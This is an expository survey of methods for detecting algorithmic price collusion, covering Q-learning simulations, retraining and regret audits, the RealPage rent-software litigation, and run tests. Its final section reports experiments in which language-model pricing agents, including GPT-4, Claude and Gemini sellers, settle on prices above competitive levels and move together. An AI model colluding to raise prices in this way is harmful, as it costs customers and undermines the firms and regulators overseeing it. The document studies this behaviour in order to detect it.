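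An analyst who can copy the real programs doesn't have to guess how they learn. Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had finished learning and paired them with partners from other simulations. Profits had been 85% of the way to the monopoly level, but fell to about 20% of the way because the new partners had not learned to coordinate with each other. The rematched sellers are a natural baseline because they are the same programs without a shared history. The baseline has to come from the first periods after the switch, because once the sellers resumed learning, profits rose again and the sellers' behavior settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

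### Tests that need more than prices

Regulators may be able to require more than a list of past prices. Three tests make use of such access, and each asks a different question:

| Test | Question | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Could a seller earn more by learning again while its rival's policy stays fixed? | Control of both programs, or a detailed log from one seller |
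| Strategy graph | Do prices return to normal by way of a few low-price situations? | Each program's answer to every possible situation |
| Regret audit | Would other prices have earned more against the prices rivals actually charged? | Prices, sales and the probability of each price in every period |

**Retraining.** Courthoud froze one colluding seller's policy and retrained the other by making it experiment again. The retrained seller found a more profitable strategy, whether or not the sellers could see each other's prices. When the frozen seller always charged the competitive price, retraining made no difference. Courthoud concludes that a gain from retraining is a sign of collusion.

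The test should work best on poorly learned collusion. In about half of the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the sellers reached a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing its policy while the other's stayed fixed. Retraining cannot reveal collusion in these cases because there is no better policy to find. Across all their simulations, the average possible gain was only 0.2%. Courthoud's competitive comparison is also an easy case for the test because that seller's price was fixed in advance. A seller that learns to compete makes mistakes that a retrained rival could exploit, which would look like collusion.

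Courthoud acknowledges that regulators can't realistically make firms retrain their programs, since learning is expensive and every other seller would have to stop learning in the meantime. A second version of the test therefore uses only one firm's past data. It takes the most recent profit and the next situation for each combination of situation and price, and calculates the best policy from these. When the sellers could see each other's prices, the new policy chose more competitive prices but didn't earn significantly more, probably because it fitted noise in the data.

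This version depends on past experiments. A seller that experiments 1% of the time, choosing among 15 prices, tries each unusual price only about once every 1,500 periods. Older records contain more experiments, but the rival may have behaved differently then.

**Strategy graphs.** A regulator can also check what a program would charge in every situation without letting it learn. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* draws the results as a graph, with a point for each pair of prices and an arrow to the pair that would follow. A market with three possible prices has nine points. In the simplest competitive case, all nine arrows lead to the pair where both prices are low. In a typical collusive case, only two arrows lead to the high-price pair, one from that pair itself and one from the low-price pair. The other seven lead first to the low-price pair, which is the punishment.

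The paper measures how many return paths pass through the busiest point, how many arrows lead directly to the settled prices, and how long the average return path is. It tests these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies with 15 prices. Their correlations with the collusion index, the profit measure Calvano and colleagues used, were 0.67, −0.67 and 0.57. These correlations are strong, but each accounts for less than half of the variation in the index. The paper gives no threshold for deciding that a given pair is colluding.

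Much of the variation among the 1,800 pairs came from changing how much the sellers valued the future. As another check, the paper paired policies from different simulations at a single discount factor. The average index was 0.65 for the original pairs and 0.14 for the 500 new ones. The correlation for the busiest point was still 0.69 across both groups combined, but only 0.06 among the new pairs alone, because their graphs kept large bottlenecks from the earlier training even when the sellers were charging competitive prices. A program trained to collude with one partner could therefore raise an alarm while competing honestly with another. The number of arrows leading to the settled prices had a stronger correlation among the new pairs, at −0.46.

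The method can also miss sellers that respond to a price cut by charging low prices forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. The graph then splits into separate parts, and the measures cover only the largest, which may look competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the paper classed as competitive had a higher price in a part of the graph that the measures left out. Learned policies rarely used grim triggers, because a single experimental price cut would have ended the collusion permanently.

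Testing a pricing program in every situation is practical only in small markets. Two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one period have 225 situations, but three sellers with the same prices and a memory of two periods have more than 11 million. The regulator also has to make sure that the program it tests is the one the firm uses.

**Regret audits.** Regret is the extra profit a seller would have made by charging different prices if everything else had stayed the same. Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as non-colluding if its regret shrinks towards zero over time. They use a strict version called calibrated regret. For each price, they check whether the seller would have made more profit by charging a different one on the occasions when it used that price.

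They show why this matters with a seller that can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would earn more, so a simpler measure finds no regret. But charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 would earn more, and calibrated regret detects this.

The audit checks separately whether each hotel chose its best prices, so it needs no model of the demand the hotels share. It doesn't treat matching prices as suspicious, because hotels in a business district all charge more during the week, when demand is higher.

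Regret audits and retraining can give different results for the same sellers. Retraining lets the rival's fixed policy respond to a price cut, so a cut that the rival punishes isn't profitable. A regret audit leaves the rival's past prices unchanged, so the same cut looks profitable. Two sellers with a perfectly stable system of punishments would pass a retraining test and fail a regret audit.

The audit estimates what other prices would have earned, so the seller must occasionally try them and record the probability of each. Each sale is weighted by one divided by the probability of its price, so a sale at a price with a 1% probability counts 100 times. The original audit required every price to have some chance of occurring in every period. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement and assumes that a price the seller never tries would have sold as much as the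 next lower price it does try. If demand never rises with price, the untried price could not have sold more than this, so missing data counts against the seller.

The regulator also needs to know the seller's costs fairly accurately. In a simulation in the same paper, two Q-learning sellers that experimented 1% of the time mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the best competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's true cost was 0.1, which gave an estimated regret of 0.012 per period. If its cost had been 0.3, the estimate would have been 0.003, because a high price makes more sense for a seller with high costs. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 possible.

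That comparison leaves out the audit's allowance for sampling error, which is very large for sellers that experiment so little. With 19 prices and a million periods, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, even though a seller's loss per period is always below 1, so honest sellers would fail the audit along with colluders. More experiments help, but the audit still needs a lot of data. With ten prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, and a threshold of 5% of the highest price, the formula guarantees a reliable result only after about 6.8 billion periods. This is a worst-case guarantee, so less data may be enough in practice. The paper recommends the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

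## Apartment rents set with shared data and software

The sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated shared a market, but each learned to set prices on its own. Many American landlords get rent recommendations from one company, RealPage, whose software has used private data from competing buildings. Their rents may move together because they face the same demand, because they use the same program to respond to it, or because they agreed to use the program to reduce competition. A run test can't distinguish these explanations unless its null model accounts for demand.

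### What the software took in and recommended

RealPage is the largest American supplier of commercial software for pricing ordinary rental apartments, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, collected rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the systems landlords use to run their buildings. A third, Lease Rent Options, used data that landlords typed in themselves.

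AI Revenue Management uses three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit at a property. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. The software combines these estimates with other inputs to work out supply and demand at the property, then recommends a rent for each floor plan.

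RealPage used competitors' data to train the models, and the software used it again each time it calculated a rent. For a building with less than two years of records, or too few units of one type, the software could also use another building's history to estimate how renters would respond to prices. The settlement now stops competing owners in the same metropolitan area from using the same building's history this way, because it could align their rents.

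The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level. It alleged that landlords who used the software discussed pricing strategies at RealPage meetings.

*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) quotes a 2023 study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that buildings with pricing software raised rents in booms and lowered them in busts, compared with other buildings in the same market. The study also found that wider use of the software could raise rents, both in buildings that used it and in those that didn't. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) cites an estimate that the software added $3.8 billion a year to American tenants' rents.

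Calder-Wang and Kim's first finding raises a problem for run tests. If software makes rents follow demand more closely, two buildings that use it will change their rents in the same direction more often, even if their owners never agreed to anything.

### Settlements and state laws in late 2026

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share private data and use its software in a way that aligned their rents. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

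With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a rent. It may train models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limit on how far the software can lower a rent must apply equally to increases, and landlords must be free to reject its recommendations.

The government has also negotiated with the landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, one of the country's largest apartment managers, describes a proposed settlement from September that would bar Pinnacle from agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, another manager, would extend the same ban to tacit agreements.

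Renters brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025.

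North Carolina's case against RealPage was still active after the federal settlement, according to Charlotte's WSOC-TV. In the Tennessee litigation, five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

The federal settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and the defendants who settled with renters deny any. According to the official website for the renters' settlement, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court had not decided who was right. Researchers therefore can't treat these buildings as confirmed cases of collusion when checking whether a statistical test works.

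State legislatures are also acting, and *2026 State Legislative Trends in the Northeast* (Hussein, 2026) lists bans on algorithmic rent-setting among the year's trends in housing law. Terziev and Gulker object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026) that fragmented and vague legislation leaves software companies and landlords unsure what is legal. In the previous Congress, a Senate bill would have banned any pricing algorithm that uses competitors' nonpublic data or was trained on it. The bill was stricter than the RealPage settlement, which allows training on old data.

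### Fifteen matching days

Suppose an outsider has 200 days of asking rents from two competing buildings that both change their rents every day. A success is a day when both rents move in the same direction, and the longest run of successes is 15 days.

If agreement were a coin flip, the hand calculation Segal used for game four would put the probability of a run of at least 15 at 93.5/32,768, or about 0.003. An analyst who made that assumption and used a 5% threshold would raise an alarm.

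Now suppose demand rises or falls at random each day, and each building independently follows it 89% of the time. The buildings then agree with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.80, because both tend to follow demand, just as the two petrol stations followed the wholesale price. At that rate of agreement, Markov chain embedding gives a 0.78 chance of a run of 15 or more, rather than the earlier figure of 1 in 350.

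| Chance that the buildings agree on a given day | Typical longest run in 200 days | Chance of a run of at least 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 28 | over 0.99 |

At 80% agreement, an alarm at the 5% level should require a run of 30 days, twice as long as the one observed. Twenty buildings form 190 pairs, and if shared demand makes every pair agree 80% of the time, an analyst who treats a 15-day run as suspicious will flag about 148 pairs. A Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for the number of tests but not for a wrong success probability.

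### Taking demand into account

One fix is to let the probability of a match vary from day to day with market conditions. The analyst estimates how likely each building is to raise its rent given the season, local vacancies, costs and anything else both owners could see. These estimates give each day's match probability, which replaces the single value in the Markov chain.

This gives the right p-value for the longest run, but the longest run may then be the wrong statistic to test. Suppose 100 of the 200 days fall in the summer leasing season, when demand is easy to read and the buildings agree 95% of the time. The other 100 are in winter, when they agree half the time. A run of 15 is almost certain to occur in summer, but the chance of one in winter is about 0.001. A run of 15 in winter therefore deserves attention, but it would not be significant in a test of the longest run over all 200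 days.

Ranking the runs by probability, as Rosenthal did with chess streaks, solves this. Fifteen matches have a probability of 0.46 on specified summer days and 0.00003 on specified winter days. Replays of the whole record then show how unlikely the most surprising run would normally be.

The other fix is to test residuals, the part of each rent change that market conditions don't predict. If the predicted increase is 2% at both buildings, but one raises its rent by 2.5% and the other by 1.5%, both rents rise but the residuals have opposite signs. The coin-flip calculation is reasonable again for residuals, provided the model is right and the residuals don't persist from day to day.

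Rents often don't meet that last condition. A building that is expensive for its market today will probably still be expensive tomorrow, so the residuals from a model of rent levels will keep the same sign for long periods. Suppose each building's residual has a 0.9 probability of keeping its sign each day. The residuals of two independent buildings will still match in sign on half of all days, but a matching day will be followed by another 82% of the time, which raises the chance of a 15-day run of matches from 0.003 to about 0.7. Modelling daily changes instead of levels may help, and so may simulating residuals with the same persistence.

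### What to hold fixed

Residuals still contain every shared influence that the model leaves out. Suppose both buildings use the same private occupancy forecast, which the analyst can't see, and each residual follows it 80% of the time. The residuals will match on 68% of days, and a run of at least 15 will have a probability of 0.17, about 60 times the coin-flip figure. Whether the forecast is accurate or contains an error that both buildings copy, the analyst could infer from a long run that the buildings have something in common, but not what it is. Agents built on the same language model can similarly share hidden influences.

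Adding data can also make the test miss coordination. An analyst with access to RealPage's systems could include the software's recommendations in the model of each building's rent. If landlords mostly accept the recommendations, the remaining deviations will be small and unrelated, and the test will find no coordination. But the government alleged that the landlords coordinated through the software, so controlling for its recommendations removes the alleged coordination from the data being tested.

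The settlements suggest one way to choose which data to include in a null model. Willow Bridge's proposed judgment treats asking rents, amenities and availability as public if anyone can readily find them. It treats signed rents, discounts, applications, occupancy and lease expirations as sensitive, and as nonpublic unless the public can readily find them. A null model that includes costs and public data but excludes competitors' nonpublic data would test whether rents moved together more than they could have without landlords sharing nonpublic data. The test could still reject the null model because the analyst left out a public influence on rents.

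Past rents are harder to classify, because landlords can respond to each other's listings either to compete or to coordinate. The Pinnacle settlement, for example, bars the company from using software that limits rent cuts based on competing properties' rents. If two buildings used such software and the analyst used their own records to estimate how each responds to the other's past rents, the model would learn the limit on rent cuts and include its effects in the baseline.

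A better approach is to keep past rents in the model but estimate the response using data from landlords who are not under suspicion, such as those in similar cities where few buildings use the software. The model then accounts for ordinary reactions to a competitor's listing, and a stronger reaction remains in the residuals. This depends on finding a comparable market. Nearby buildings that don't use the software may be a poor choice, since Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents in such buildings could rise too.

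### When collusion keeps prices still

Colluding sellers may also stop changing their prices when demand changes, and a run test then has no matching moves to count. Ye studied this possibility with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues used. Demand was high or low with equal probability in each period, and both sellers knew which before they set their prices. They had no costs and sold identical products, and the seller with the lower price took the whole market. Each chose from 11 prices between 0 and 5, and remembered both sellers' last prices but not the last state of demand.

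A monopolist in this market would charge 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. Ye ran 1,000 simulations for each discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.96, both sellers settled on one price regardless of demand in 48% of the simulations. That price averaged 2.64 across these simulations and earned them 81% of the monopoly profit. In another 29%, prices were higher when demand was high.

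Ye tested whether the constant prices were collusive by forcing one seller to undercut the other by the smallest possible amount. The cut was unprofitable in 83% of cases when demand was low and 69% when it was high, because both sellers charged low prices for several periods afterward. Undercutting is more tempting when demand is high because the seller immediately wins more customers.

The price probably stays constant because the sellers don't remember past demand. If a rival charged less last period, a seller can't tell whether the rival was responding to the market or cheating. When the price is supposed to stay constant, any cut is clearly cheating. Ye reports that sellers that remember past demand still collude, but that a different pricing pattern becomes the most common. The constant price therefore depends partly on how the programmer designed the sellers.

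An analyst looking for this kind of collusion should count periods in which a price doesn't change. Demand in Ye's market changes from one period to the next half the time, so a price that followed demand would stay the same with probability one half. A run of 15 unchanged prices in 200 periods would then have the same 0.003 probability as in the coin-flip example, while a rigid price would stay unchanged throughout.

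Competitive prices can be just as steady, though, as in Calvano and colleagues' market. Ye's sellers also settled on one price, close to 0.5, when they cared little about the future, because competition drives the price to near zero at any level of demand. Unchanged prices are suspicious only where competitive prices would have changed, as apartment rents normally would when buildings fill up.

At intermediate discount factors, between about 0.70 and 0.85, the sellers most often charged less when demand was high, which reduced the gain from cheating in a boom. A test of matching moves would detect that their prices moved together, but not that they moved in the opposite direction to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim found that prices in real apartment markets moved with demand, and Ye attributes the difference to stronger competition there.

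The sellers in Ye's study earned less when they could see demand than when they couldn't. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, found the same for sellers with high discount factors, but those with low discount factors earned more when they could see demand. They warn that restricting shared information could strengthen collusion. Their warning is a reason to test such restrictions, but it is weak evidence against the RealPage settlement because the simulated third party reveals only the state of demand. The government objected to the use of detailed data from competitors and to rules that pushed rents up.

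### Testing for an agreement to adopt the software

Parallel rents alone don't prove the agreement that American antitrust law requires. The most convincing evidence is a record of the parties arranging it. Without one, courts look for "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement a more likely explanation than independent choices. One of the strongest is conduct that would be unprofitable unless competitors did the same. Adopting pricing software doesn't clearly qualify, because its better predictions of demand can earn a landlord more than it costs, even if no rival buys it.

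European law can require less proof. In the *Eturas* case, an online booking system told travel agencies that it had capped their discounts. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that courts may presume agencies aware of the message took part in the coordination, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or offered other evidence that they had not.

Harrington proposes a new plus factor, which is whether the average price that users of the software charge rises as more competitors adopt it. In his model, a developer designs a pricing program and sells it to landlords. The program can adjust rents to demand, which landlords can't do themselves. A landlord will pay at most the extra profit it earns by using the program.

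If landlords decide independently whether to adopt the software, its developer has no reason to raise the average rent above the competitive level. A landlord who declined the software could undercut all the buildings that used it, so higher rents would increase the profit from declining more than the profit from adopting, and the developer would have to lower its fee. If the landlords have agreed that either all or none of them will adopt, no landlord can decline while the others adopt. The developer then earns most by maximising the landlords' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The rent rises as more landlords join the agreement, because fewer outsiders remain to undercut them.

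A numerical example shows the difference. Let each landlord's demand be a − 2p + P, where p is its own rent, P is the average rent of its competitors and a is the strength of demand, which averages 300. With no costs, the competitive rent is 100. Harrington's formulas then give these results:

| Share of landlords using the software | Users' average rent, independent adoption | Users' average rent, agreed adoption | Non-users' rent, agreed adoption | Rise in users' rent when a rises by 30, either case |
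|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 107 | 101 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 117 | 102 | 10 |
| 75% | 100 | 131 | 106 | 12 |
| 100% | 100 | 150 | – | 15 |

The last column shows why a run test can't detect the agreement. At any adoption rate, the software responds to demand in the same way whether or not the landlords agreed to adopt it. The agreement only adds a constant amount to every rent, so users' rents rise and fall on the same days with or without it, and their match sequences are identical. Harrington's test instead compares average rents across cities or years with different adoption rates.

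The test needs more data than a run test does. An investigator has to know which landlords adopted the software, what they charged, and what else affected their rents. Harrington notes that investigators can get the first two from the companies through legal discovery. He also reports that research on German petrol stations has applied the test and found a positive result. Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that rents can rise with adoption is consistent with that result.

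Neither result proves an agreement. Harrington's model does not include learned collusion. If programs learn to collude more successfully when more sellers use them, average prices will rise with adoption even if every seller bought the software independently. The test may therefore show that the software weakens competition without showing that its users agreed to adopt it.

Differences among landlords can also distort the test's results. If landlords with high costs adopt first, the users' average rent may fall as landlords with lower costs join, which could hide an agreement. If landlords adopt sooner where demand is growing, rents will rise with adoption even without an agreement. Harrington suggests using differences in adoption that are unrelated to rents, such as those that arise when the software's developer has too few staff to install it everywhere at once.

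The test fails if every landlord in a city belongs to the cartel but only some use the software, because the average rent is at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate. When the test indicates an agreement, it doesn't identify the landlords who joined it, so investigators need other evidence against each one.

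## Language-model agents built on the same model

A language model can start setting prices at once because it learned about markets in its training, whereas a Q-learning seller may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn a market. The firm only has to write a prompt, so many firms may run their agents on the same few base models, the trained language models behind the agents. Landlords who used RealPage's software knew they had a supplier in common, but two firms may not know that their agents share a base model. Their agents will still share whatever habits the model's training produced.

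### The first language-model sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, a seller received its costs, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two sellers could influence each other only through their prices.

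The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the seller to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it to avoid anything that undermines profitability, while the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were significantly higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. The second prompt gave the model no new information. When the researchers asked 20 fresh copies with the first prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, all of them answered yes.

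Concern about price wars was part of the explanation. When the researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the seller set a substantially higher price than it had originally. The sellers also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and then raise them again over several periods, much as the Q-learning sellers did.

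These first results date from the winter of 2023–24. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive level, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reproduced the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same market and prompts, and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The two sellers' average prices were nearly equal in most runs, including many in which both were close to the competitive price. A test that counts similar prices as successes would flag these sellers whether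 or not customers were paying too much.

### When the models differ

In these experiments, both sellers used the same model. If that is what makes high prices possible, mixing models should lower them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this and other differences between sellers, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination ten times in the same two-seller market:

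| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | 1.80 | 22% |
| One that values future profits, one that ignores them | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, both valuing future profits | 1.78 | 21% |

Prices fell when two copies of one model had different goals or information. They hardly fell when models of different sizes had the same goals, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. Replacing one language model with a Q-learning seller had a larger effect, and prices did not settle within 1,000 periods.

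Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, with prices 11% above the competitive level for four sellers and 3% above it for five. But they measured both against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With four sellers and the same demand formula, the competitive price is 1.33, so the four sellers' average price of 1.63 is about 23% above the competitive level.

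*Who Leads and Who Collects* used models from four developers in a market with four sellers. The models were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with their reasoning settings at the minimum. The study covered every market with one model, every market with two sellers from each of two models, and a market with one seller from each. It ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, and the monopoly price is 2.05:

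| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

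The GPT sellers' index is negative because they charged so much that customers stopped buying. Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller from each model was less collusive than the average single-model market, but the evidence for the other combinations is weak after accounting for the number of comparisons. The paper also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of sellers using models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

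High prices are therefore weak evidence that sellers share a model. Opening prices are better evidence. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50. No seller had seen a rival's price yet, so the sellers can't have matched by responding to each other's prices.

In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, the sellers settled on a price of 3.00. A run test on the settled prices would show four sellers in almost perfect agreement. But 3.00 is so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

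Matching prices may persist even when agents would earn more by pricing differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested language models in games that reward players for choosing alike or for choosing differently. According to a summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), the models' choices stayed about as similar when the rewards favoured difference, while human players adjusted. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which prices and capacity responded to the agents' choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules. This matters for a run test, which measures that duration.

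### Twenty models bidding on the same orders

Sellers that see each other's prices may charge similar amounts because they share a model or because they respond to each other. To measure the effect of a shared model, an analyst has to account for the information both agents act on. Xu and colleagues did this with language-model bidders in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

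The study used 20 models from 19 developers and gave each model three different prompts, which made 60 agents. All the agents bid on the same 200 synthetic orders, once at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The 60 agents form 60 pairs that share a model and 1,710 pairs that do not.

For each agent, the researchers predicted the bids from features of the orders. They then measured how strongly each pair's residuals were correlated. Because the answer depends on how good the prediction is, they compared three auditors:

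| Auditor | What it uses to predict bids | Correlation within a model | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Order size and volatility | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| B | Those two plus urgency, complexity, number of competing bidders and quoted spread | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| C | All six, with their squares and the product of every pair | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

These results are for a temperature of 0.3. Auditor C, the strictest, fits its 27 terms to four-fifths of the rounds and predicts the remaining fifth, then repeats this until it has predicted every round. This prevents it from fitting noise in the bids it predicts.

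Moving from A to B removed all the measurable correlation between different models, which had come from features that A ignored. It removed only about half the correlation within a model. Under auditor C, the 95% interval for the average correlation within a model is 0.030 to 0.078, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation varies widely around this average, from 0.17 for one developer to −0.05 for another.

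The correlation weakened as the temperature rose:

| Temperature | Within a model, auditor A | Within a model, auditor C | 95% interval for auditor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 |

Under the strictest auditor, only the interval at temperature 0.3 excludes zero. The estimate there is about 4.6 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction for picking the best of five temperatures. A permutation test of the downward trend gives a p-value of 0.002.

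The trend makes sense because each agent's randomness is independent, so adding more weakens the effect of whatever the agents share. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require higher temperatures, but this would change little for agents already running at 1.0, which *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports as the default at all four of its providers. That paper also notes that GPT-5 models accept no other value.

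Most of the 20 models were small or already old at the time of the experiment, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models might have more in common, or less.

### How many rounds a test would need

A run test uses a match rate instead of a correlation. A residual is high if it is above its median and low otherwise, and two agents match when their residuals are both high or both low. If the residuals are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the match rate is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

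To see why, imagine a random point in a plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Draw two axes through the centre, with an angle θ between them whose cosine is ρ. The point's positions along the two axes then behave like the two residuals. They have opposite signs only when the point lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with angle θ. This has probability 2θ/2π, or θ/π, so

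match rate = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.053 gives a match rate of 0.517. Independent agents would match half the time, so the shared model adds about 17 matches per 1,000 rounds. A small shared habit is enough to produce this. Suppose a model bids high 59% of the time on half of the orders and 41% of the time on the rest, for reasons the auditor can't see. Two agents using it would match with probability 0.59² + 0.41², or about 0.516.

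The simplest test counts matches and raises an alarm if there are too many. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a match rate m, the number of rounds needed is approximately

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(m(1 − m))) / (m − 0.5))²

With m = 0.517, detecting the dependence in one pair takes about 5,400 rounds, with a range of about 2,500 to 17,000 across the confidence interval. With the 200 rounds in the experiment, the test would detect the dependence in a typical pair only about 12% of the time. Xu and colleagues detected it by combining 60 pairs.

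A match count ignores how high or low each bid was, which is part of the problem. Testing the correlation directly would take about 2,200 rounds.

The longest run does far worse than either. In 5,400 rounds, the typical longest run of matches is 11.4 for independent agents and 11.9 for agents with a match rate of 0.517. An alarm at 16 matches in a row would have a false-positive rate of 4% and would detect the shared model only 6.5% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 10³⁰ rounds. The longest run is useful for finding a period of strong coordination, but it is almost useless for detecting weak dependence spread evenly over the record.

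Testing a group works much better than testing a pair. If ten agents share a model and every pair has a correlation of 0.053, the variance of their average residual is 48% larger than if they were independent. A test of that variance needs only about 80 rounds for the same 80% chance of detection. But the analyst has to know which agents to group, and a missing market variable would also increase the variance.

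All of these tests compare agents with each other, since tests of a single agent's own series can miss dependence between agents.

### Shared errors in forecasts and exam questions

In forecasting, however, models built separately by different developers seem to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 already resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The correlation was then 0.78.

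Xu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that forecasts have a right answer, which all competent models approach, while bids do not. Spiro's way of measuring errors may matter more, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error contains the same outcome.

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated just because both are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1 without looking at the questions, and half the answers are yes. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts 1/12, so the errors have a correlation of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, even though the forecasters share no habits. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from similar questions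 and the same formula.

The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared training, though Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes. The 0.77 has the same problem as the prices at the two petrol stations, which both followed the wholesale price. A better measure would compare the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no.

Other studies provide better evidence that models share mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unknown quantities. The average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.827, which fell to about 0.65 when extreme quantities counted for less. The correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after the study removed the models' shared tendency for errors to vary with the size of the quantity. The models tended to be wrong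 in the same direction on the same questions, for reasons other than the quantity's size. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than other models.

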